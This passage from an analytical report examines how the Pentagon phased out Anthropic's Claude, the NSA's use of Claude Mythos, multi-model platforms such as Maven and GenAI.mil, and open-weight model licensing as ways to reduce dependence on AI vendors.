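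Both accounts could be partly right. Maven is a large platform, and Palantir may have made another model the default while Claude still ran some older workflows or remained available as a backup. An exemption from Davies could also have kept Claude in use. Officials tend to count a system as moved once the new model works, even if users can still open the old one and so say it hasn't gone. If neither explanation is right, one of the accounts is wrong, and only records of which model answered Maven's requests could show which.

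In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said of Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon, "It's already been replaced", and added that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was well placed to know because Palantir runs Maven, but Palantir also depends on the Pentagon's goodwill for Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion. His statement supports the view that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, but it doesn't settle what happened in September. His claim of "no operational impact" is also hard to reconcile with the Excel work in March, unless he meant only that no mission suffered.

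### How the forecasts compared

Most outsiders expected the replacement to take longer than it did.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to remove Claude | Hegseth, February | About seven months |
| Three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool on classified networks | Defense One's sources, February | Three to five months for Maven, if Michael is right |
| Twelve months or longer to replace the capability | The same sources | About seven months, by officials' account |
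| 12 to 18 months to certify a system that replaces an existing one | Joe Saunders, contractor, March | About seven months for the whole migration |
| More frontier models widely available on GenAI.mil before summer | A defense official, February | August 31 for ChatGPT and Grok |

The last outcome, reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), shows that the Pentagon could be slow even on an unclassified system and with companies it wanted to use.

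The forecast from Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, may have been right for ordinary replacements, in which a new system takes the place of an old one. But in Maven, the Pentagon kept Palantir's platform and changed the model inside it, which should require much less review. The three large new vendors had held Pentagon contracts since the previous July, and by early March Michael had already reached terms with OpenAI and brought xAI into classified work.

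Pressure from the top must also have helped. A Secretary who has publicly called a decision final can get paperwork signed that would otherwise wait for months. A government that switched vendors quietly, to save money or to get around a minor restriction, might come closer to Saunders's estimate.

The seven months also measure the time taken to remove Claude, which isn't quite the same as replacing everything it did. An office that gave up an agent and went back to Excel would count as fully migrated. The officials' 90% figure has the same weakness, since Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

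### Costs paid once and costs that recur

Some of these costs arise only the first time a government works with a vendor. Others recur at every switch, and several recur even when the government installs the same vendor's next model. The table sorts them roughly.

| Cost | First move to a new vendor | Later move between approved vendors | New version from the same vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the company for classified work | Yes | No | No |
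| Approving the cloud service | Yes, unless the model runs in an approved one | Rarely | No |
| Finding every use of the old model | Yes | Less, if someone kept the inventory | Less |
| Reconnecting data | Yes | Some | Little |
| Testing security and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusting prompts, workflows and agents | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Learning the model's typical errors | Yes | Yes | Some |

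The last column matters because each new version of Claude is a separate model that completely replaces the old one. Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of release, so the Pentagon would have had to keep testing models and adjusting prompts even if it had never quarreled with Anthropic. Changing vendors therefore adds only the work and expense beyond what the next upgrade would have required.

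This makes the switching cost considerably lower the second time. In the earlier example, with a switching cost of 5, a single-vendor government would accept a restriction unless the best substitute was at least 87.5% as good as the leading model. If 3 of those 5 units are one-time costs, the next switching cost is 2, and the threshold falls to 85%. The change is small here, but it would matter much more to a vendor whose model was barely better than its rival's.

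Michael drew a similar lesson from the dispute. He said that, even apart from the quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because any vendor might fall behind. He wanted several vendors on identical terms. Running them side by side costs more each year in testing and training, but staff already know the alternatives when one vendor refuses a use.

Returning to Claude would be cheaper for the same reason. Many staff know the model, and contractors that planned for its reinstatement may have kept some of their connections to it. The Pentagon would have to lift its ban and test the current version, but much of the original work would still be useful.

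## Bargaining without a ready substitute: the NSA and Claude Mythos

While most of the Pentagon was removing Claude, its National Security Agency (NSA) began using a newer and more powerful Anthropic model. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign computer networks and helps protect the government's classified systems. The Pentagon had formally blacklisted Anthropic in early March, but in May officials said the NSA was close to signing a contract that limited surveillance of Americans, one of the two subjects on which Anthropic and the Pentagon had failed to agree.

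### How the NSA came to use Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. It considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a general release, so it gave access to only about 40 organizations, 12 of which it named, through Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work. Later that month, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two sources who said the NSA was using the model, one of whom said its use was spreading within the Pentagon.

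The NSA first used Mythos to search its own systems for weaknesses and then Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June, the Financial Times reported that the agency was also using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help. The targets could include networks in China and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, but it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the NSA could do all this without an argument over the two bans.

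The NSA may not have been breaking the Pentagon's rules. Hegseth had allowed six months for the phase-out. On March 26, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had also temporarily blocked the measures Anthropic challenged there, though the second supply chain designation stayed in force. But a phase-out gives an agency time to stop using software it already has, and the NSA was adopting new software. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, eventually authorized the agency to continue.

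This exception weakened the government's case in court. When the California court ruled against the blacklisting in August, it cited the government's continuing talks about Mythos as a reason to doubt that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic.

### Why rivals could not step in

The main obstacle was hardware, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, which reprinted a New York Times report from May. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which combines an ordinary processor with the graphics processors that do most of a model's calculations. Nvidia sells these chips in racks that let dozens of processors work together on one very large model. The racks need liquid cooling and enormous amounts of electricity, so an agency can't simply install them in an older data center.

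Intelligence agencies run most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud, in data centers physically separate from the commercial ones. The agencies hadn't budgeted enough in earlier years to prepare these sites for the new chips, so the CIA and the NSA had trouble even testing the latest ChatGPT. Mythos also ran more efficiently on the new chips, but it could run on the previous generation.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon didn't cover the NSA, so the company and the government would have needed a separate deal even if the chips had been available.

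The NSA may have had alternatives to Mythos, which The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* describes as supposedly the only short-term fix. The agency could presumably have run an older ChatGPT on its existing hardware, and OpenAI could perhaps have adapted a newer one, though that would have taken engineering time and sacrificed some speed. The agency could also have moved some work to unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. Officials didn't explain why Google or xAI couldn't help. One possible reason in Google's case is that it runs Gemini on its own cloud, while the agencies mostly use Amazon's.

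Even so, Mythos had much less competition inside the NSA than outside it, because the agency couldn't use a rival model that its computers couldn't run, however well that model scored on tests.

### The terms reported in May

U.S. officials told the Times that the NSA's classified contract would leave out the "any lawful use" clause and would bar the agency from using the model on Americans' data. They mentioned no restriction on autonomous weapons, a limit that would matter less to an agency that mainly collects intelligence.

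The White House wanted the contract to serve as a model for other companies, and intelligence officials hoped it would lead to an agreement with OpenAI. This could matter more than the contract itself, because the agency could not avoid the restriction by changing vendors if every vendor's contract contained it. But at the start of May the Pentagon had signed eight companies on the opposite terms, so the government was promoting two incompatible kinds of contract.

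Anthropic and the government were still finalizing the contract in May, and there appears to be no public confirmation that they signed it. Because the contract is classified, they might never announce a signing. The NSA was still working with Anthropic in June, possibly under earlier arrangements. The reported terms are therefore evidence of what the government was prepared to accept in May, and may differ from any final agreement.

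### Did Anthropic have leverage?

Anthropic got further with the NSA than it had with Hegseth. In February, the Pentagon refused to keep Claude if the contract banned mass surveillance of Americans. Three months later, officials described a similar limit as acceptable for the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. Anthropic had risked a contract worth up to $200 million to keep its ban, so the government had good reason to believe Anthropic would refuse again.

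The officials, however, said the agencies were comfortable with the limit because the law already forbids the NSA and the CIA to gather intelligence inside the United States and restricts how they collect information about Americans abroad. For the same reason, White House officials didn't think intelligence work needed the "any lawful use" clause. If they were right, Anthropic mostly got the NSA to promise not to do things the law already forbade.

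This explanation is probably too simple, because the NSA lawfully holds a lot of data about Americans. When it intercepts a foreigner's messages, it also collects the words of any American in the conversation, and its rules let it keep and search some of them. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the agency's director confirmed that it also bought some records of Americans' internet traffic, which it could do without a warrant. Unlike a clause that only restated the law, a ban on using Mythos on any American's data would cover this material.

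The officials' description suggests the broader version, but the answer depends on the contract's definitions. A strict ban would also be awkward to follow, since the NSA often can't tell whether an intercepted message involves an American until a person or a model has read it.

The Pentagon had made a similar concession in OpenAI's March amendment, which covered intentional domestic surveillance. The NSA's reported limit would go further only if it also covered data the agency collected unintentionally.

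The earlier decision rule shows why the case is hard to interpret. Suppose again that the leading model's permitted work is worth 100 and switching costs 5. The table shows what an agency limited to one vendor would lose and gain by leaving Anthropic.

| Value of the forbidden use | Weak substitute (*s* = 0.5) | Close substitute (*s* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loses 55, gains 2.5: stays | Loses 10, gains 4.75: stays |
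| 20 | Loses 55, gains 10: stays | Loses 10, gains 19: leaves |

The agency leaves only if it has a close substitute and cares a lot about the forbidden use. In May the NSA had no close substitute and, by the officials' account, little interest in the forbidden use. Either fact alone would explain why it accepted the limit, so we can't tell from this case which one mattered. A better test would come once the newest rival models run on classified networks. If the NSA still accepts the limit then, the limit probably doesn't hinder it much.

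The White House also seems to have cared less than Hegseth about the principle of having no restricted vendors. If Hegseth had made the final decision, the NSA might have lost access to Mythos despite the shortage of alternatives.

### Paying to end the shortage

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, partly to build facilities that could run Grace Blackwell. That is 45 times the maximum value of Anthropic's main Pentagon contract. The White House and members of Congress were already worried that the agencies were falling behind in AI, so the full amount should not be counted as the cost of ending dependence on one vendor.

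As of May, the $9 billion still needed approval from Congress. Lawmakers settle most intelligence spending in classified documents, so the public may not learn directly what they decided. The administration was also redirecting $800 million already in the budget, a step called reprogramming, to get some computing capacity sooner.

New spending could not quickly end the shortage of classified computing capacity, because cloud companies can't easily convert commercial data centers to classified work. Classified sites have stricter security rules and must stay separate. Amazon had announced a $50 billion expansion of its government cloud in 2025, and experts still expected the agencies to need more than the $9 billion. Anthropic would keep much of its advantage during construction.

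The new chips would let the NSA compare Mythos with the newest ChatGPT on its own networks, and would make a threat to switch much more believable. They wouldn't necessarily lead the NSA to drop Anthropic, since they would also make Mythos cheaper to run.

### The June cutoff

The government itself interrupted the NSA's access to Mythos. On June 12, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. The order forced Anthropic to disable both models for all users (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*). A week later, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

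One of Defense One's sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The Economist's defense editor, citing a U.S. official, wrote that the NSA's red teams had lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing. Red teams attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

The NSA had apparently been getting striking results with Mythos. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team test of internal networks.

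The kind of access affects bargaining because a vendor or regulator can end access through a program like Glasswing almost at once, whereas Anthropic can't shut down a copy that already runs on a classified network. If the NSA had its own copies of the earlier versions, that would explain why it might have kept them.

The administration soon reversed course. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organizations, the same day OpenAI gave one of its own new models a limited release (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Nordqvist put the expected number at more than 100 companies and institutions. The Commerce Department lifted the export limits on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic planned to start restoring general access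 the next day. By July 7, CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, was reportedly using Mythos to look for bugs in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

With the controls gone, the NSA could presumably return to Mythos 5 in July, but there is little direct evidence that it did. In late August, the California court wrote that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in a range of sensitive settings.

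The D.C. Circuit's September ruling left the NSA's position uncertain. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority accepted that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a national security risk, but left the President and the Secretary to balance the competing risks. That arguably leaves room for an exception like the one Wiles granted. If the NSA was still using Mythos on classified networks that month, Emil Michael must have left it out of the migration figures that Vincent reported.

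## Platforms and integrators that make models interchangeable

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months, partly because its classified software relied on only one language model. The department now wants platforms that offer several models, so that it can drop one by changing a setting. So far, its two main platforms, GenAI.mil and Maven, only partly meet this goal.

### How a multi-model platform works

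A multi-model platform is software that connects users to models from several makers. An analyst might use one to request a summary of last week's reports about a port.

1. The analyst logs in once, with the same account for every model.
2. The platform checks which documents this person may see and retrieves relevant passages from the databases connected to it.
3. It combines the passages, the question and any standing instructions into one prompt.
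4. A routing layer reads the name of the chosen model and sends the prompt to a server that runs it.
5. The platform displays the answer and records the request.

The prompt travels through an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs. Palantir's *LLM provider compatible APIs* describes a platform that lets programs use every maker's models through one Palantir login and applies the same rules on data storage, location and volume to all the models.

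The platform can send the next prompt to a different model because a language model doesn't retain earlier requests. Each prompt has to contain all the context the model needs.

The API limits how interchangeable models can be. A common request format makes switching easy, but users lose features that only some models have. One user of Palantir's tools complained in *LLMs in the Model Catalog do not allow all options* that the common format left out a Gemini feature that forces answers into a fixed structure. Palantir also accepts requests in each maker's own format, which keeps more of the features but ties the program more closely to one maker.

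### What carries over to a new model

| Part of the system | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Documents and data connections | Stay in the platform |
| Access rights | Stay in the platform |
| Logs of past requests and answers | Stay in the platform |
| Prompts and agents | The instructions stay but may need rewriting |
| Fine-tuning | Lost, though the training examples are reusable |
| Test results | No longer apply, though the test questions are reusable |

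*Fine-tuning* is extra training that adjusts a model's parameters for a particular job. The adjustments don't carry over to another model, so an agency that switches has to repeat the training on the new one, if its maker allows fine-tuning.

A good platform also makes the remaining work easier, because engineers can test the new model on real requests from the logs. Palantir's *Model Catalog* describes a page where builders try two models on the same task. According to the same document, when a maker retires a model, Palantir keeps the logs, but any workflow that still depends on the model stops working.

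### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Almost 1.7 million people had used it by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31. All three are approved for Impact Level 5.

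Adding a model took months. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on the ChatGPT version began in February and that an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July. A defense official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text, and that people should be able to choose a model for each task.

GenAI.mil is more like a shared entrance to separate products than the routing platform described above. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the site "hosted a link" to Gemini at its launch. It now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok as separate products. Grok users save their methods as "playbooks", ChatGPT users build custom GPTs, and Gemini users build agents with a Google tool called Agent Designer. If Google left, Gemini users would probably have to rebuild their agents elsewhere.

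Users built more than 103,000 of those agents in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). On May 1, about two weeks later, the Pentagon claimed "hundreds of thousands". At the earlier pace the total would have been roughly 145,000, so either people had started building agents much faster or the Pentagon was counting differently.

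Most of these agents do modest tasks, and the popular ones draft routine staff documents for a person to review. By mid-April users had run agents 1.1 million times, an average of about 11 runs per agent, and many people may have tried theirs once and then stopped using it.

This helps explain why the official mentioned earlier told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil didn't let users build agents. Agent Designer had been available since March, and the Pentagon was training sailors to use it in July. But the official also said the portal had no API access. Without an API, staff can't connect the models to their own software, so they can't build an agent that reads incoming mail and acts on it. The official probably meant agents of this kind, while the Pentagon was counting saved assistants as agents.

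Simple agents are also easy to replace. If each of the 103,000 took 15 minutes to rebuild, replacing them all would cost about $2 million at the $80 an hour assumed earlier. Agents connected to the Pentagon's other systems would be much harder to move, but GenAI.mil doesn't yet allow such connections.

### Maven

Palantir is Maven's integrator, and its software connects the system's parts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes several layers. The bottom layer consists of data feeds, of which one command's version had 179 in 2024. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite images for possible targets. A map displays the results, and planning tools let users compare the available weapons, order a strike and check its effects.

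Maven uses language models through a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which lets users ask questions about documents, build assistants and create automated functions without writing code. The rest of Maven runs without them. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If every maker of language models refused, Maven would slow down, but the Pentagon could still use it to find and strike targets.

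Palantir calls AIP "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with many models. Commercial customers can choose from a long list, but on classified networks Claude was the only choice for a long time. Such a platform gives a government no extra bargaining power until the government has more than one model running.

When alternatives are available, each part of an organization can choose its own model. Rozouvan and Barton reported for Janes, a defense publication, that the Marine Corps had decided by March 20 not to use Claude in Maven, while other forces still relied on it.

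### Marketplaces and the civilian platform

Cloud companies run marketplaces where customers can rent models from many developers through one account. Amazon's is called Bedrock, and Microsoft offers models through its Azure cloud. Palantir's *Supported LLMs* lists Claude as available through Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic itself. Amazon also carries models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies.

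Having several sellers of the same model protects a customer against trouble with one cloud. Palantir's government customers can get OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra from either Microsoft or Amazon at Impact Levels 4 and 5. But OpenAI makes the model in both cases, so a second seller is little help if OpenAI refuses.

Government customers may also have to wait for the newest models. Palantir lists GPT-6.2 Astra as available only to commercial customers, while several Gemini 4 models are available at Impact Level 5. An agency at that level that wanted to replace Gemini with OpenAI's best model would have to use an older OpenAI model instead.

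In August 2025, the General Services Administration opened USAi, the civilian counterpart of GenAI.mil, so that agencies could try models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in one place. That month it also agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February, the administration announced it was removing the company from USAi. Agencies that had only been trying Claude there could switch to another model on the same site.

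### The eight agreements of May 2026

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. It promised "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", meaning it wouldn't depend on any one supplier. It called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but they supply quite different things.

| Company | Main contribution |
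|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed frontier models |
| Google | Closed frontier models and a cloud |
| SpaceX | The Grok models, through xAI |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Clouds that run other companies' models |
| Nvidia | Chips and open-weight models |
| Reflection | Open-weight models |

The categories are rough, since Amazon also makes its own models, but Emil Michael likewise classed Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

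A government that wants a closed frontier model can choose from three makers under the eight agreements. The cloud companies make those models easier to reach, but they can't replace the models if all three makers refuse.

The announcement also made the agreements sound more complete than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already under contract while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available and didn't disclose any payments.

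### Whose terms apply

A contract normally binds only the parties that agree to it. When the Pentagon gets a model through Palantir, the maker's restrictions bind the Pentagon only if Palantir passes them on.

In ordinary business, platforms do pass a model maker's terms on to their customers. *Supported models*, from the data software company Databricks, makes customers responsible for following those terms wherever the model runs. Anthropic used a similar arrangement for defense work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to Anthropic's special military usage policy, including the two bans.

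If an integrator accepted a restriction from the model's maker but left it out of its own contract with the government, a forbidden use might put the integrator in breach even though the government had broken no promise. The maker could then bring a claim against the integrator or stop supplying it, but would have a weaker claim against the government.

The Pentagon wanted the "any lawful use" clause to cover contractors and subcontractors as well. An integrator that promises the Pentagon any lawful use can't safely offer a model whose maker forbids some of those uses, so it has a commercial reason to prefer makers with looser terms.

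Platforms also help a government impose its own terms, because the owner of a platform with millions of users can demand the same contract clause from every company that wants to reach them. According to the court, when the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing in fall 2025 how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic kept its two bans, and Claude was never added to the platform.

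### What the maker can see or switch off

In February, people familiar with the matter disagreed about how much Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use of its models. One told Axios that the company had visibility and was confident the Pentagon followed its policies, while another was skeptical (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*). The California court's finding that Anthropic had no direct view supports the skeptic. So does Anthropic's question to Palantir about the Venezuela raid, which it wouldn't have needed to ask if it could see for itself.

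The platform's logs could reveal a forbidden use, but on a classified network only the government and perhaps the integrator's cleared staff can see them. An integrator that reported its customer would risk losing far more business than the model's maker could offer it. Even on unclassified systems, the maker may see little of how its model is used. Palantir enforces "zero data retention", under which the company running the model doesn't keep the requests, so it can't review them later.

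The maker's power to switch a model off also depends on where the model runs. On Palantir's commercial platform, the maker sets the date when a model stops working. On a classified network, Anthropic could only withhold the next version, and that threat is weaker when the platform offers several models.

### Dependence on the platform's owner

Platforms reduce a government's dependence on any one model, but they can increase its dependence on the company that owns the platform. The assistants and functions that staff build in Maven use Palantir's tools. Every US combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March, the Pentagon decided to make it a *program of record*, a permanent program with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for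 fiscal year 2027.

Suppose again that the permitted work is worth 100 and the forbidden use 20. Under the earlier decision rule, if switching models costs 5, a single-vendor government leaves a restrictive model maker once the best substitute is 87.5% as good. If a platform cuts that cost to 1, the threshold falls to about 84%. Now suppose that the platform's owner imposes the restriction, and that replacing the platform costs 30. The government would accept the restriction even if an equally good platform were available, because it would spend 30 to gain 20. These figures are invented, but rebuilding Maven would surely cost far more than changing the model inside it.

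Palantir has shown little sign of wanting to restrict the Pentagon. It took over as Maven's main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018 over employee protests, and it earns a lot from military work. It is more likely to use its power in negotiating prices and contract terms than in refusing the Pentagon.

A government can limit this dependence by owning the platform. The Pentagon plans to extend GenAI.mil to Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. That would give staff another way to use language models on secret documents without going through Palantir. The expansion wouldn't replace Maven's map, data feeds or targeting tools. As long as GenAI.mil remains a set of separate products, much of what users build there will also depend on the company whose product they chose.

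## Open-weight and government-built models

A government can own its AI platform and still depend on vendors for the models. To reduce that dependence, it can download an open-weight model, pay a company to build a dedicated one, or train its own. Downloading is by far the cheapest option and usually the best way to get around a refusal. Training its own model may cost a government hundreds of millions of dollars and produce one no better than those it could have downloaded.

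### Running a downloaded model

To run an open-weight model, a government needs enough chips to hold the model's parameters in memory. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. They take up about 1,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, and Nvidia's widely used H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. The parameters alone require 13 chips, so two servers with eight chips each would leave some room for users' prompts. An H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, 16 of them cost about $384,000 a year.

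That pays for one copy of the model, which might be enough for a small program. A portal for three million people would need many copies, and classified work would need chips inside a secure site. But a government can choose an open-weight model that suits the chips it already has, which the NSA couldn't do with the newest ChatGPT.

The government also needs engineers to install the model, test it and get it accredited. No vendor sends updates, so the same engineers have to find and install a better model every few months. Even then, the government stays some months behind the best closed models.

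A government that downloads an open-weight model has a copy that nobody can withdraw. It can also change the model's behavior. Many makers train their open-weight models to decline harmful requests, but researchers have repeatedly undone this training with a small amount of fine-tuning. The maker can restrict only future models, by not publishing them or by publishing them on stricter terms.

The Pentagon's eight May agreements include two with American suppliers of open-weight models. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models. Reflection, a start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models, with Nvidia as lead investor. The War Department announcement doesn't name the models or licenses, so it is hard to tell how much these two suppliers add to the Pentagon's options.

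### What the licenses allow

Anyone who downloads a model accepts a license, and some licenses restrict what the model may be used for.

| License | Example | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek's R1 | None |
| Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | None |
| Llama community license | Meta's Llama | A list of forbidden uses, including military ones |
| Nvidia open model license (2025) | Some Nemotron models | Permission ends if the user removes a safety guardrail without a comparable replacement |

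The MIT license requires little more of users than keeping the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they change, and it grants permission to use the maker's relevant patents. Its copyright permission is expressly irrevocable, so a company that regrets a release can't withdraw that permission. OpenAI can bargain with the Pentagon over how ChatGPT is used, but it has no say over the use of gpt-oss, which it released under Apache 2.0.

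Meta published Llama's parameters but attached an acceptable use policy that banned, among other things, "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". GZERO Media noted that some open-source advocates say the policy means Llama isn't truly open source.

On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defense and national security. It made the same exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Its ban on such uses remained for everyone else. A restriction on a kind of use had become largely a restriction on certain governments, which were the ones Meta had the least power to stop.

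### Why Meta could not enforce its ban

Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military were using Llama. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), which carries the Reuters report, describes a paper by six researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it for gathering intelligence and answering operational questions. Other papers described using Llama for police work and for training electronic warfare strategies.

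Meta called any use by China's military unauthorized, but it had few ways to act on this. The researchers had downloaded the model, so Meta had no requests to inspect and no accounts to close. Fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, so someone who saw its answers might not recognize Llama. Outsiders learned of this case because the researchers published their work, which a military that wanted to hide its use of the model would not do.

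ChatBIT may have had little military value. The researchers claimed it outperformed models about 90% as capable as GPT-4 but didn't explain how they measured this, and Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called its 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean". The case is therefore weak evidence that open models gave China an important military capability, but it is good evidence that a license can't keep a military from using them. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise concluded that Meta's policy was hard to enforce once the models were public (RSIS 2025).

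Even with proof of a breach, Meta would have had no realistic prospect of getting a court to stop the Chinese military. A license is also weak protection against the US government. Federal law lets a copyright owner sue the government for money in the Court of Federal Claims, but not get an order to stop the use, and the same rule covers contractors acting with the government's authorization. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's parameters at all. If a federal agency ignored a license's ban, the maker could probably get compensation at most, and only long afterward.

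A license has more effect on companies. A contractor that sells a product based on Llama has to tell its customers what the product contains, has assets that Meta could sue for, and may want Meta's cooperation later. This is probably why American defense contractors needed the November exception, while the Chinese researchers went ahead without one.

### Paying for a dedicated model

A government that needs more than a general open-weight model can hire a company to adapt one. On the day Meta made its exception, the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict. Because Scale built it from Llama, Meta's license also applied to it. A government that commissions such a model therefore has two sets of terms to check, the contractor's and the original developer's.

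EdgeRunner AI, a start-up that makes models for soldiers, avoided this problem by starting from the smaller version of gpt-oss, which has an Apache license. It fine-tuned the model on 1.6 million records drawn largely from military documents. In October 2025 the company reported that the fine-tuned model roughly matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on EdgeRunner's own tests of military tasks, including combat medicine and cyber operations. EdgeRunner had an incentive to choose favorable questions, but the result is plausible for work that depends on knowing doctrine and procedures. It also fits the earlier finding that many government uses don't need a frontier model.

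Small dedicated models can also work where large ones can't, because a model that fits on a laptop doesn't need a cloud connection. Defense One (2026) pointed out that the American frontier models do need one, which makes them unreliable for troops in the field and unusable for autonomous weapons. OpenAI presented cloud-only access as a safeguard, but it limits only OpenAI's own models, and the Pentagon can get a small model for the battlefield from another supplier.

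The government has to supply the data for this kind of work and cleared staff to prepare it. Its control over the finished model depends on the contract. If it gets the parameters and the right to modify them, it can keep using the model after a dispute with the developer and hire another company to improve it. If it only rents access, the new vendor can also refuse.

France chose a national vendor. Its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French AI company, in December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and engineers, on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry's AI agency, which began with a budget of about €300 million a year, oversees the agreement. The ministry did not publish its price.

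Mistral could in principle still refuse a use, but it would be refusing its own government, which has far more influence over it than over an American company. Mistral has published some of its strongest models, such as Mistral Large 3, under the Apache license, so the ministry could keep using those and would mainly lose access to Mistral's engineers and future versions. France pays only for its own use, while private investors, who put €1.7 billion into Mistral in September 2025, bear most of the development cost.

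### The chat systems the US military ran itself

The US military had its own chat systems before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT in June 2024 for unclassified work. It attracted 80,000 users in three months and 700,000 before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. So the Air Force didn't close it for lack of interest. The Army had its own system, CamoGPT, and blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025.

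The government ran both systems, but it does not seem to have trained a large model from scratch for either. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes a platform that retrieves documents and lets users ask a language model questions. The platform had an authority to operate, so the Air Force had already accredited it.

NIPRGPT shut down on December 31, 2025, months earlier than planned, to make way for GenAI.mil and its commercial models. *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* quotes an Air Force spokesperson who called NIPRGPT a "pathfinder" for showing the technology's value and collecting data on how people used it. An Air Force memo obtained by DefenseScoop tied the closure to the end of the current contract, so the military relied partly on a contractor even for a system it described as its own.

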